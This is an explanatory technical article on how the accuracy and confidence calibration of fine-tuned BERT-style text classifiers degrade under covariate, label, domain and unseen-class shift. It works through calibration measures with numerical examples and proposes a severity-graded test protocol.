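# How the accuracy and confidence of BERT-style language models degrade under distribution shift

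## What is a BERT-style model's confidence, and in what ways can its data shift?

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. A common way to build one is to take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, made this method standard. RoBERTa and many later models follow BERT's design. For each text, the classifier returns a label and a probability for that label. Users can use this probability to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person.

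Distribution shift means that the texts a classifier receives in use differ from those in its training data. The spelling may be worse, complaints may be more frequent, or the subject may be different. The classifier's accuracy can then fall, and if its confidence doesn't fall too, users get no warning of the errors. Most experiments that increase a shift step by step and measure both accuracy and confidence in BERT-style models date from 2020 to 2023. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds newer BERT-style models and large generative models.

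### From a text to a confidence

A BERT-style classifier that sorts film reviews into negative, mixed and positive might receive the review "Slow to start, but a wonderful film". It first splits the review into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The original model, presented in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and puts a special classification token in front of every text. In the smaller of its two versions, each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, to its left and to its right. A transformer network that turns a whole text into vectors this way is called an encoder. In generative models such as GPT, a token's vector can use information only from the tokens before it.

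After the last layer the classifier takes the final vector of the special token and multiplies it by a table of weights with one row per class. For three classes this adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the 110 million that the model already has. The products are three raw scores, or logits, which can be any numbers at all. Say they come to 3 for positive, 1 for mixed and −1 for negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

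pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. In the example, exp(3) is 20.09, exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(−1) is 0.37, which sum to 23.17. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 86.7% for positive, 11.7% for mixed and 1.6% for negative. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, which is positive, and its confidence is that probability, 86.7%.

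Softmax uses only the differences between the scores, so scores of 103, 101 and 99 give the same probabilities as −97, −99 and −101. The probabilities also add up to 100% whatever the text is. The model can therefore label a text "positive" with high confidence even if the text fits none of the three classes and gets a low score for each.

The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in a corpus of 3.3 billion words (books and English Wikipedia), blanked most of them out, and had the model restore the originals. Fine-tuning then uses the labelled reviews to adjust all the weights, including the 2,304 new ones. It minimizes a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. The loss is 0.14 when that probability is 86.7% and 0.01 when it is 99%. So even when the model labels every training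 review correctly, training can still lower the loss by driving the scores further apart. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) offer this as an explanation of overconfidence in large networks, meaning confidence that exceeds accuracy.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. In the example that Guo and colleagues use, 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. As a formula:

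P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

The bar stands for "given that". A stricter version covers every class, not just the top one. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with three classes. Among all texts to which the model assigns the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the first class should be right for 90%, the second for 7% and the third for 3%. Work on text mostly uses the weaker version. No finite test set holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so measures such as the expected calibration error group predictions with similar confidence.

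A classifier can be well calibrated without being accurate. One that ignores the text and returns "positive, 50%" for every review is perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half of the reviews are positive, even though it can't tell positive reviews from negative ones. On a collection in which 20% are positive, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high, although the classifier hasn't changed. The P in the formula always refers to a particular population of texts, which is why Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes calibration as relative to one distribution and unlikely to hold on another.

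### Ambiguous texts and missing data

A confidence of 55% can have two causes. The text may be ambiguous, as in "You will never see another film like it", which can be praise or a warning, so careful readers will disagree about it. Or the text may be clear to people but resemble too little of the training data, as with a review written in recent slang. Uncertainty from ambiguity is called aleatoric or data uncertainty, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic or model uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve their uncertainty about the word and not about the coin toss.

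Even well-chosen texts can be ambiguous. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 human judgements on each of some 4,600 examples from tests of everyday inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement was high on a noticeable share of them, though this share says little about text in general because earlier annotators had already split on these examples. Training data usually omit such disagreement, recording a 60 to 40 vote as just the majority label. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue that training on majority labels forces a model to express false certainty about texts on which people disagree.

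Disagreement among annotators also causes a problem for the definition of calibration, which assumes that each text has one right label. Baan and colleagues consider an ideal classifier that reproduces the human vote exactly. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a text, it predicts the majority label with 60% confidence. It is always right when scored against the majority label, so it counts as badly underconfident under the formula above. It could only become calibrated under that formula by misstating how people judge the text. The problem comes from scoring against the majority vote, since the same classifier would be calibrated if it were scored against the label of one annotator drawn at random.

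Softmax gives a single figure that does not separate the two causes, and a lack of relevant data does not reliably lower it. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) point out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that people often misread the softmax output as a measure of how much confidence in the prediction is justified. Training fits the network's scores where there are examples. The same function also produces scores far from those examples, where nothing prevents a large gap between them. The model can therefore give a confidence near 100% for a text unlike any in the training data.

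The standard way to tell the two apart is to ask whether more data would help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman find this criterion blurry, because additional information can also take the form of new features. For example, the review above is no longer ambiguous if the classifier also sees its star rating. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes an objection that matters more for shifted data. Suppose that every training example comes from one region, and that the labels in a second region depend on a hidden fact that leaves no trace in the first. More examples from the first region then can't reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single labelled example from the second can remove it. Young therefore splits model uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from another source would remove. If the second region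 does appear in the training data, but only rarely, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to its share.

Real texts rarely divide so cleanly, and film reviews carry some information about restaurant reviews. But the example shows why a larger training set doesn't always fix a shift. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is too simple for machine learning, and notes that researchers use the two terms in incompatible ways.

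### Four kinds of shift

Let X be the text and Y its correct label. P(X) describes which texts occur and how often, and P(Y) gives the proportion of each class. P(Y | X) gives the probability of each label for a given text, and P(X | Y) describes how texts are distributed within a given class. The share of any text-label pair equals both P(X) × P(Y | X) and P(Y) × P(X | Y), so a change in one of these four distributions generally changes another. The types of shift differ in which distributions stay fixed.

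| Shift | Example for the film-review classifier | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Reviews full of typos | P(X), and with it P(X given Y) | P(Y given X) |
| Label shift | A flood of negative reviews | P(Y), and with it P(X) and P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) |
| Domain shift | Restaurant reviews | Potentially all four | Nothing for certain |
| Unseen-class shift | Texts that are not reviews | P(X), and P(Y) through a class absent from training | The list of labels the classifier can return |

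Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or form, but the correct label for a given input stays the same. For example, "A wonderfl flim" is as positive as "A wonderful film", but the encoder receives a different input because the tokenizer splits a misspelt word that is missing from the vocabulary into several smaller tokens. A classifier that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly would remain calibrated under any covariate shift. A real classifier learns an approximation that is good for texts like those in its training data, and its performance suffers on inputs where the approximation is poor. The definition no longer applies when there are enough typos to destroy the meaning or turn "not bad" into "bad", because the original label is then wrong for the altered text.

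Label shift is less intuitive because it changes the correct probability for a text that hasn't changed. Suppose that every review is either positive or negative, and that "left me speechless" appears in 2% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones. If the two classes are equally common, a review with these words has a 67% chance of being positive. Then a film angers its audience, and 90% of incoming reviews are negative. People still write each kind of review as they did before, but now only 18% of the reviews with these words are positive (0.1 × 2% against 0.9 × 1%). A classifier trained on the balanced collection will still return 67% unless someone corrects it for the new proportions. As Moreo explains, label shift is typical of problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, while covariate shift is typical of problems in which the input causes the label.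 Reviews fit the first case if the label is an opinion the writer already held, and the second if an annotator assigns the label after reading the text.

In a domain shift, the texts come from a different source, genre or time than the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the content of a text into background features, which have no connection with the label, and semantic features, which do. Between film reviews and book reviews, the background features change ("movie" becomes "book"), while "best" and "beautifully" keep their meaning. A domain shift that changes only background features is a covariate shift with a larger vocabulary, but domain shifts often change more than that. For example, "completely unpredictable" is usually praise in a film review but a complaint in a restaurant review, so P(Y | X) changes for some wordings. The share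 of positive reviews may also differ between films and restaurants.

In unseen-class shift, the model receives texts that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. The same paper gives the example of a flight-booking dialogue system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Every label the classifier can return for these texts is wrong, so its accuracy on them is always zero. The only open question is whether its confidence, or some other score, can be used to detect them.

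Real shifts often mix these types. A review site that adds restaurants may also gain users who type on their phones and mostly write when they are annoyed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* therefore classifies shifts by their most prominent change. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, note that it is often hard to tell whether text data has shifted at all, and in what way. Part of the difficulty is that unlabelled texts provide information only about P(X). A rise in angry vocabulary may mean more negative reviews or just a ruder style, and we can't tell which from the texts alone.

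### Three standard ways of changing the probabilities

Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 2, the scores 3, 1 and −1 become 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the confidence in "positive" drops from 86.7% to 66.5%. With T = 0.5, it rises to 98.2%. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that no other linear transformation of the scores has this property, and that a higher temperature always means more uncertainty in a classifier. Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled data held out from training. If that set is so small that the model happens to make no errors on it, the fit pushes T towards zero and the confidence towards 100%. Guo and colleagues assume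 that the held-out data and the later test data come from the same distribution, which is no longer true after a shift.

An ensemble consists of several separately trained models whose probabilities the user averages. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses five networks by default, each trained on the full training set from its own random starting weights and with the examples in its own random order. Fine-tuned encoders usually start from the same pretrained weights, so only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples differ. If five members give a restaurant review probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30% for "positive", the average is 68%, which is lower than three of the members' own probabilities. Many methods use the spread between members as a sign of missing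 knowledge. Young disputes this, proving that in two idealised training regimes the spread depends on the training procedure and not on how much the data leave undetermined.

Monte Carlo dropout averages several predictions from one model. Dropout switches off random units of the network at each training step, and users normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same text through the network repeatedly, and average the predictions. They interpret this as an approximation to averaging over many plausible settings of the weights. The method needs no second training run, but each prediction in the average requires its own pass through the network.

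## How is calibration measured when accuracy is falling too?

Under distribution shift, a classifier usually gets more texts wrong and its average confidence changes. Its confidence may also become better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. No single measure covers all three changes, and some measures of calibration change with accuracy even when calibration stays the same.

### A worked example

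Suppose a two-class classifier is tested on 1,000 labelled texts before and after a shift. It returns only two confidences, 95% and 70%.

- Before the shift, 700 texts get a confidence of 95%, and 95% of these answers are right. The other 300 get 70%, and 70% are right.
- After the shift, 500 texts get 95%, but only 80% of these answers are right. The other 500 get 70%, and half are right.

Accuracy falls from 87.5% to 65%. In the formulas below, n is the number of texts, cᵢ is the confidence for text i, and aᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

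The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

signed gap = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − aᵢ)

Before the shift, mean confidence and accuracy are both 87.5%, so the signed calibration gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is 0. After the shift, accuracy falls by 22.5 percentage points to 65%, while mean confidence falls by only 5 points to 82.5%. The gap is now +0.175, and the positive sign means the model is overconfident.

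The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the size of the gap over the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are their accuracy and mean confidence. With one bin for each of the two confidences, ECE is 0 before the shift and 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.175 after it.

ECE equals the signed gap here because both groups are overconfident. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that, in general, the calibration error is at least as large as the signed gap. In their extreme case, a model assigns 25% confidence to half of the inputs and 75% to the rest, but the true frequencies are 75% and 25%, so the signed gap is 0 and the calibration error is 0.5. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the calibration error into a part from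 overconfidence and a part from underconfidence. The two parts add up to the calibration error and their difference is the signed gap, so readers can calculate both parts from those two numbers.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened, over all K classes:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Here pᵢₖ is the probability that text i gets for class k, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Some authors leave out the division by K, which doubles the score for two classes. In the example the score is simply the mean of (cᵢ − aᵢ)², and it rises from 0.096 to 0.236. It splits into three parts:

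Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ_b (n_b/n) (conf(b) − acc(b))², the squared calibration error
- resolution = Σ_b (n_b/n) (acc(b) − acc)², which is large if accuracy differs a lot between bins
- uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc), where acc is the overall accuracy

Uncertainty adds 0.118 to the Brier score and reliability adds 0.031, while resolution subtracts 0.009, for a total increase of 0.140. Most of the increase therefore comes from lower accuracy and only a small part from worse calibration.

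This version of the split treats whether a prediction is right or wrong as the outcome. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that uses the labels themselves, so uncertainty depends only on the class proportions and a loss of accuracy appears as lower resolution. If the two classes in the example are equally common and the errors fall evenly on both, resolution drops from 0.154 to 0.045, while reliability is the same as before. Published splits are comparable only if they use the same version.

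Log loss is the loss that fine-tuning minimizes, averaged here over the test texts:

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(correct class)

Log loss rises from 0.32 to 0.71. A model that always answers 50% would score 0.69 on log loss and 0.25 on Brier, so the shifted classifier is worse than this by log loss and slightly better by Brier. The two measures disagree because log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. The 100 wrong answers with 95% confidence make up a tenth of the texts but 42% of the log loss, and a single probability of zero for the correct class would make log loss infinite. Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on extreme probabilities as a drawback of log loss, and insensitivity to rare events as a drawback of the Brier score.

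The last two measures use only the order of the confidences. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Before the shift, 665 right and 35 wrong answers have the higher confidence, and 210 right and 90 wrong answers have the lower. This gives (665 × 90 + ½ (665 × 35 + 210 × 90)) / (875 × 125) = 0.74. After the shift, the same calculation gives 0.66.

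The risk-coverage curve describes selective prediction, in which the classifier answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold t:

coverage(t) = share of texts with cᵢ ≥ t
risk(t) = share of wrong answers among those texts

With a confidence threshold of 90%, the classifier answers 70% of texts before the shift and gets 5% of those wrong. After the shift, it answers 50% and gets 20% of those wrong. Before the shift, a user who accepts at most 10% errors could get answers to 87.5% of texts by adding a random selection of the less confident answers, equal to 17.5% of all texts. After the shift, no threshold meets that limit.

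| Measure | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.875 | 0.650 |
| Mean confidence | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| Signed gap | 0 | 0.175 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.175 |
| Brier score | 0.096 | 0.236 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.031 |
| Resolution (of right and wrong) | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Uncertainty (of right and wrong) | 0.109 | 0.228 |
| Log loss | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 5% | 20% |

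Resolution and AUROC both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but resolution rises while AUROC falls. Resolution can be larger when errors are more common, because there are more wrong answers to separate from right ones. As a share of uncertainty, resolution falls from 12% to 10%.

### Honest probabilities and useful ranking

Suppose someone labels enough shifted texts to recalibrate the classifier, lowering its 95% confidence scores to 80% and its 70% scores to 50%. ECE returns to 0, but AUROC stays at 0.66 and the risk-coverage curve keeps its shape because the texts are still ranked in the same order. Afrin and Shihab prove that no strictly increasing correction of the scores changes AUROC. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), recalibrating a medical prediction model improved every strictly proper measure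 but could not improve how well the model ranked patients.

Confidence scores can also rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. A classifier that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1. At 65% accuracy, its ECE is 0.35 if the two confidences fall in separate bins.

Users need ranking to choose which texts to pass to a person first, and calibration to estimate how many errors to expect among the rest. Decisions made with a fixed threshold depend on both. Afrin and Shihab tested language models that grade other models' answers, and corrected the graders' scores with a logistic curve fitted on other tasks. The correction pushed many scores below a fixed threshold of 50%, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

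Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of texts by confidence only when there are two classes. With three classes, a model might give one text probabilities of 63%, 18.5% and 18.5%, and another 51%, 49% and almost 0%. A temperature of 2 lowers the first text's confidence to 48% and the second's to 50%, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC slightly.

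Good calibration also doesn't make up for a large loss of accuracy. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared two image classifiers in selective prediction, where a model can decline to answer. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate classifier had a lower total penalty whenever the share of declined answers was 70% or less.

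### How ECE misleads

If a model's confidence always equals its average accuracy, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced an image classifier's confidence scores with a constant, its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. ECE fell from 9.4% to 0.2%, compared with 2.6% under temperature scaling, and accuracy stayed at 85%. But log loss worsened from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275. The constant would therefore rank first in a study that reported only accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers used this pair of measures, including early work by Desai and Durrett on pretrained language models.

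The constant is also a useful baseline for shifted data. If the model's confidence in the worked example had always been 87.5%, its ECE after the shift would be 0.225, equal to the drop in accuracy. The actual ECE of 0.175 is only a little better. When a calibrated model's ECE grows by as much as its accuracy falls, its confidence has not, on average, reflected the shift.

Binning can also hide miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019, *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*). For example, a bin might hold 100 texts with 82% confidence and 92% accuracy, and 100 texts with 88% confidence and 78% accuracy. The bin's average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so it adds nothing to ECE.

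Wide bins can thus hide errors, but narrow bins contain few texts, and chance alone then produces a gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so these chance gaps add up. Minderer and colleagues show that this upward bias depends on accuracy. For the squared gap in a bin of n_b texts it equals

(1/n_b) × (Var(a) + Var(c) − 2 Cov(a, c))

where the variances and the covariance are taken within the bin. Var(a) is 0.0475 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 50%. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated model has 50 texts in each bin, all with the same confidence. Its expected ECE is about 2.5% if it is right 95% of the time, and 5.6% if it is right half of the time. A shift that lowers accuracy can therefore raise the measured ECE even if calibration remains perfect. In one comparison of image classifiers by Minderer and colleagues, the less accurate models had either higher or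 lower ECE depending on the number of bins.

Detecting a small calibration error takes more examples than many shifted test sets contain. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models with a known calibration error. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. These figures come from one simulated family of models, but they are a reason to distrust calibration differences of one or two points on a small test set.

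Finally, the usual ECE looks only at the predicted class. Suppose a review classifier states 60% positive, 30% mixed and 10% negative for a group of texts, of which 60% are positive, 10% mixed and 30% negative. Its ECE is 0, although it puts the risk of a negative review at a third of the true figure. Nixon and colleagues propose a class-wise version, which computes the error separately for each class and averages over the K classes:

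class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bₖ/n) |acc(b, k) − conf(b, k)|

Here n_bₖ is the number of texts whose probability for class k falls in bin b, conf(b, k) is their mean probability for that class, and acc(b, k) is the share of them that belong to class k. The example scores 0.13 on this measure. After Nixon and colleagues recalibrated a model on a standard image dataset by replacing each confidence with the accuracy in its bin, the usual ECE was 0.7% and the class-wise error was 2.1%.

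### Better estimates of the calibration error

The simplest remedy is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of texts. Fine-tuned classifiers give most texts a confidence near 100%, so if the bins have equal width, the lower ones are almost empty. In simulations based on ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that every binned estimator they tried was less biased with equal-mass bins. They also propose increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This method worked best on realistic models, but it assumes that higher confidence means higher accuracy, which may not be true under distribution shift.

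A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy that would be expected from chance alone. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that this estimator needs a sample size proportional to the square root of the number of bins, while the ordinary estimator needs one proportional to the number of bins. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore doubles the samples needed with the debiased estimator and quadruples them with the ordinary one.

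Kernel estimators work without bins. They estimate accuracy at each confidence level from all texts, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. The user must choose the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls off. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) reports that existing estimators are still highly sensitive to this choice. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), one such estimator converges to the true value with unlimited data, but the best kernel for a limited sample is unknown. In the tests by Roelofs and colleagues, a kernel estimator had the least bias on perfectly calibrated models and the most on realistic ones.

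Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, offer a method for two classes with nothing to tune. It sorts the texts by their probability z for one class and multiplies the errors of neighbouring texts:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − zᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊₁)

Here yᵢ is 1 if text i belongs to the class and 0 if not. In a calibrated model the errors of neighbours are unrelated, so the products average about zero. If the probabilities in some range are too high, neighbours there tend to have errors of the same sign and the average is positive. The result estimates the squared calibration error, so it isn't on the same scale as ECE.

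The most direct evidence for BERT-style models comes from Chatterjee and Barber, who tested their estimate of calibration error on four sentiment classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They used samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon or Yelp reviews. Their estimate was closer than the binned estimates to the reference value, which was the error on 50,000 reviews. Using one bin for every 20 texts always gave values that were too high. A fixed 10 bins worked for two of the models but not consistently for the other two, which were trained on film reviews and so were being tested outside their training domain.

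Berta and colleagues instead train a correction on part of the test data and measure how much it improves the probabilities on the rest. A poor correction can only make the estimate too low on average. They compared 17 estimators on two-class problems, using simulated labels with a known calibration error. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same examples overestimated the ordinary calibration error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. The predictions came from models for tabular data, so the figures may differ for text.

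Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error, however large the sample, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence.

### A measure that ignores how often each prediction occurs

Even the true calibration error can change when only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a model assigns an event a 30% chance for one type of input and 60% for another, while the true chance is 50% for both. The average error is 20 percentage points if all inputs are of the first type and 10 if all are of the second.

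*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) introduces the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), which is designed to be less sensitive to such changes. For a model with only a few distinct predictions, CKCE compares two tables with one column per prediction. One table holds the predicted probabilities, and the other holds the label frequencies among texts that received each prediction. CKCE is the sum of the squared differences between the tables. Each column has the same weight whether 10 texts or 10,000 received that prediction, so CKCE in the example is 0.1 for any mix of inputs. If the predictions vary continuously, CKCE replaces the tables with conditional mean operators, which are estimated by using a kernel to pool texts with similar predictions.

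In a simulated covariate shift, CKCE stayed level while ECE changed with the input distribution. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic then compared two classifiers on images made up to 50% darker or brighter. The same classifier was better calibrated by CKCE at every brightness, but under an older kernel measure, the better classifier depended on the brightness. With samples of 500 images, CKCE ranked four models correctly in 700 of 1,000 trials.

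This stability depends on the link between confidence and accuracy staying the same. In the simulation, each prediction belonged to a single input, so the true frequency behind it couldn't change. With text, a model may give 90% confidence to both clean and misspelt reviews, but get 95% of the clean ones right and only 70% of the misspelt ones. A larger share of misspelt reviews would then lower the accuracy at 90% confidence, and CKCE should change too. CKCE can help show whether the link between confidence and accuracy has changed, but a user who wants to know how far off the probabilities are on the texts that arrive still needs ECE. CKCE also shares the blind spot for constant models, giving a score of 0 to one that assigned every image class the same probability.

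### What to report at each severity

Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper score, such as log loss or the Brier score, beside the calibration error. Afrin and Shihab treat these scores as their main outcomes and equal-mass ECE as a secondary one. For a shift of increasing severity, a study needs a few more numbers to separate lost accuracy from lost calibration and lost ranking:

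- Accuracy and mean confidence, which together give the signed gap.
- ECE with equal-mass bins, using the same number of texts and bins at every severity. A simulation can show how much of it is chance: keep the confidences, draw each answer as right with the stated probability, and compute ECE again. If other classes matter to the user, the class-wise version belongs here too.
- The Brier score or log loss, preferably with the split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.
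- AUROC for right against wrong answers. Users can compute it for other scores as well, such as the entropy of the probabilities.
- Risk at one or two fixed coverages, and the risk and coverage at a threshold chosen on the original data. The fixed threshold reflects what happens to a user who doesn't notice the shift.

Of these, only mean confidence and the coverage at a fixed threshold are available without labels for the shifted texts.

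## How should a test over shift types and severities be set up?

A severity test takes a trained classifier, changes the test data in steps, and records accuracy and confidence at each step. The template is the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which compared methods for estimating uncertainty on images, online ads and text.

### The 2019 template

Ovadia and colleagues compared plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they affect only the last layer.

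They distorted the test sets of two standard image collections in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set with the correct labels unchanged. The ad task was to predict clicks from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. They gave each categorical feature a random new value with a set probability, and raised that probability to make the shift stronger.

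Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on original and slightly shifted images, but its ECE rose significantly at higher intensities. On the ad data, its Brier score under shift was worse than the uncorrected model's. Ensembles did best on most measures, but variational inference did best on shifted handwritten digits, and dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles on the ad data once more than 60% of the feature values were random. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ensembling. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help under medium or strong shift, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage.

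The text test was much more limited. It used a small one-layer LSTM, a type of network older than the transformer, on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 discussion groups. The model was trained on ten of the groups, and the other ten served as shifted data. The test did not vary the severity of the shift. Every shifted post also belonged to a class the model could not predict, so the test could not show how calibration changes as accuracy declines. The study therefore did not establish how transformers' calibration changes under shift.

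Later work only partly filled the gap. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared BERT and RoBERTa on original and out-of-domain data, with no intermediate levels of shift. Lee, Park and Choi (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty under Distributional Shift on Dialogue Dataset*, built graded shifts to test BERT on choosing the right reply in a conversation. But *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) still tested its method on only one shifted language dataset, compared with 15 image corruptions at five levels.

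Testing at a single severity can lead to the wrong conclusion about a method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added clouds to satellite images at increasing severity. For one encoder, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.009 at severity 1 and by 0.026 at severity 3, but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5.

### A protocol for text

Suppose a tester has news articles in 20 equally common topics and articles from a second publisher labelled with the same topics. Each source provides a test set of 2,000 articles.

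1. Split the original data at random into training, development and test sets, and remove duplicates between them. Official splits are not always random. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found a detectable shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes slant differently.
2. Fine-tune the encoder five times with different random seeds.
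3. Fit the temperature and any confidence thresholds on the development set, then freeze them together with the model. Refitting them on shifted data would test a repair, which is a different experiment.
4. Choose the severity levels and the measures before scoring the test set. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, recorded digital fingerprints of their code and planned tests before the final runs, and disclosed which test data they had already used for trial runs.
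5. Build one severity dial for each type of shift, as in the grid below.
6. Run every model on every test set and save the full list of probabilities for each text. All later measures and resampling can use these files.
7. Compute the measures recommended in the previous section at each level. Report how much they vary between seeds and between random versions of the shift.

| Test data | Levels | Fine-tuning runs | Passes over a test set |
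|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 5 | 5 |
| Typos | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% of characters | 0 | 4 levels × 3 random versions × 5 seeds = 60 |
| Harmless edits | Familiar synonyms for as many words as the typos affect | 0 | 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 |
| Changed class proportions | Dirichlet α = 10, 1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 (resamples saved results) |
| Second publisher | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% of texts | 0 | 5 (then resamples) |
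| Withheld topics | 2, 5, 10, 15 of 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 25 | 150 |

With 2,000 texts per pass, this comes to 300,000 predictions. Monte Carlo dropout with ten predictions per text would raise that to 3 million. The five original models also form one ensemble without extra training or predictions, but measuring how much ensembles vary requires training several ensembles.

### How each dial works

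**Typos.** *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses a simple method in which each character has a fixed probability of an error, which is a deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. Inserted and substituted letters come from neighbouring keys. Even low error rates affect many words. With errors in 5% of characters, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one, and with 10% about 41% do. Keeping the errors from each level and adding more at the next helps, because adjacent levels then differ only in the added errors.

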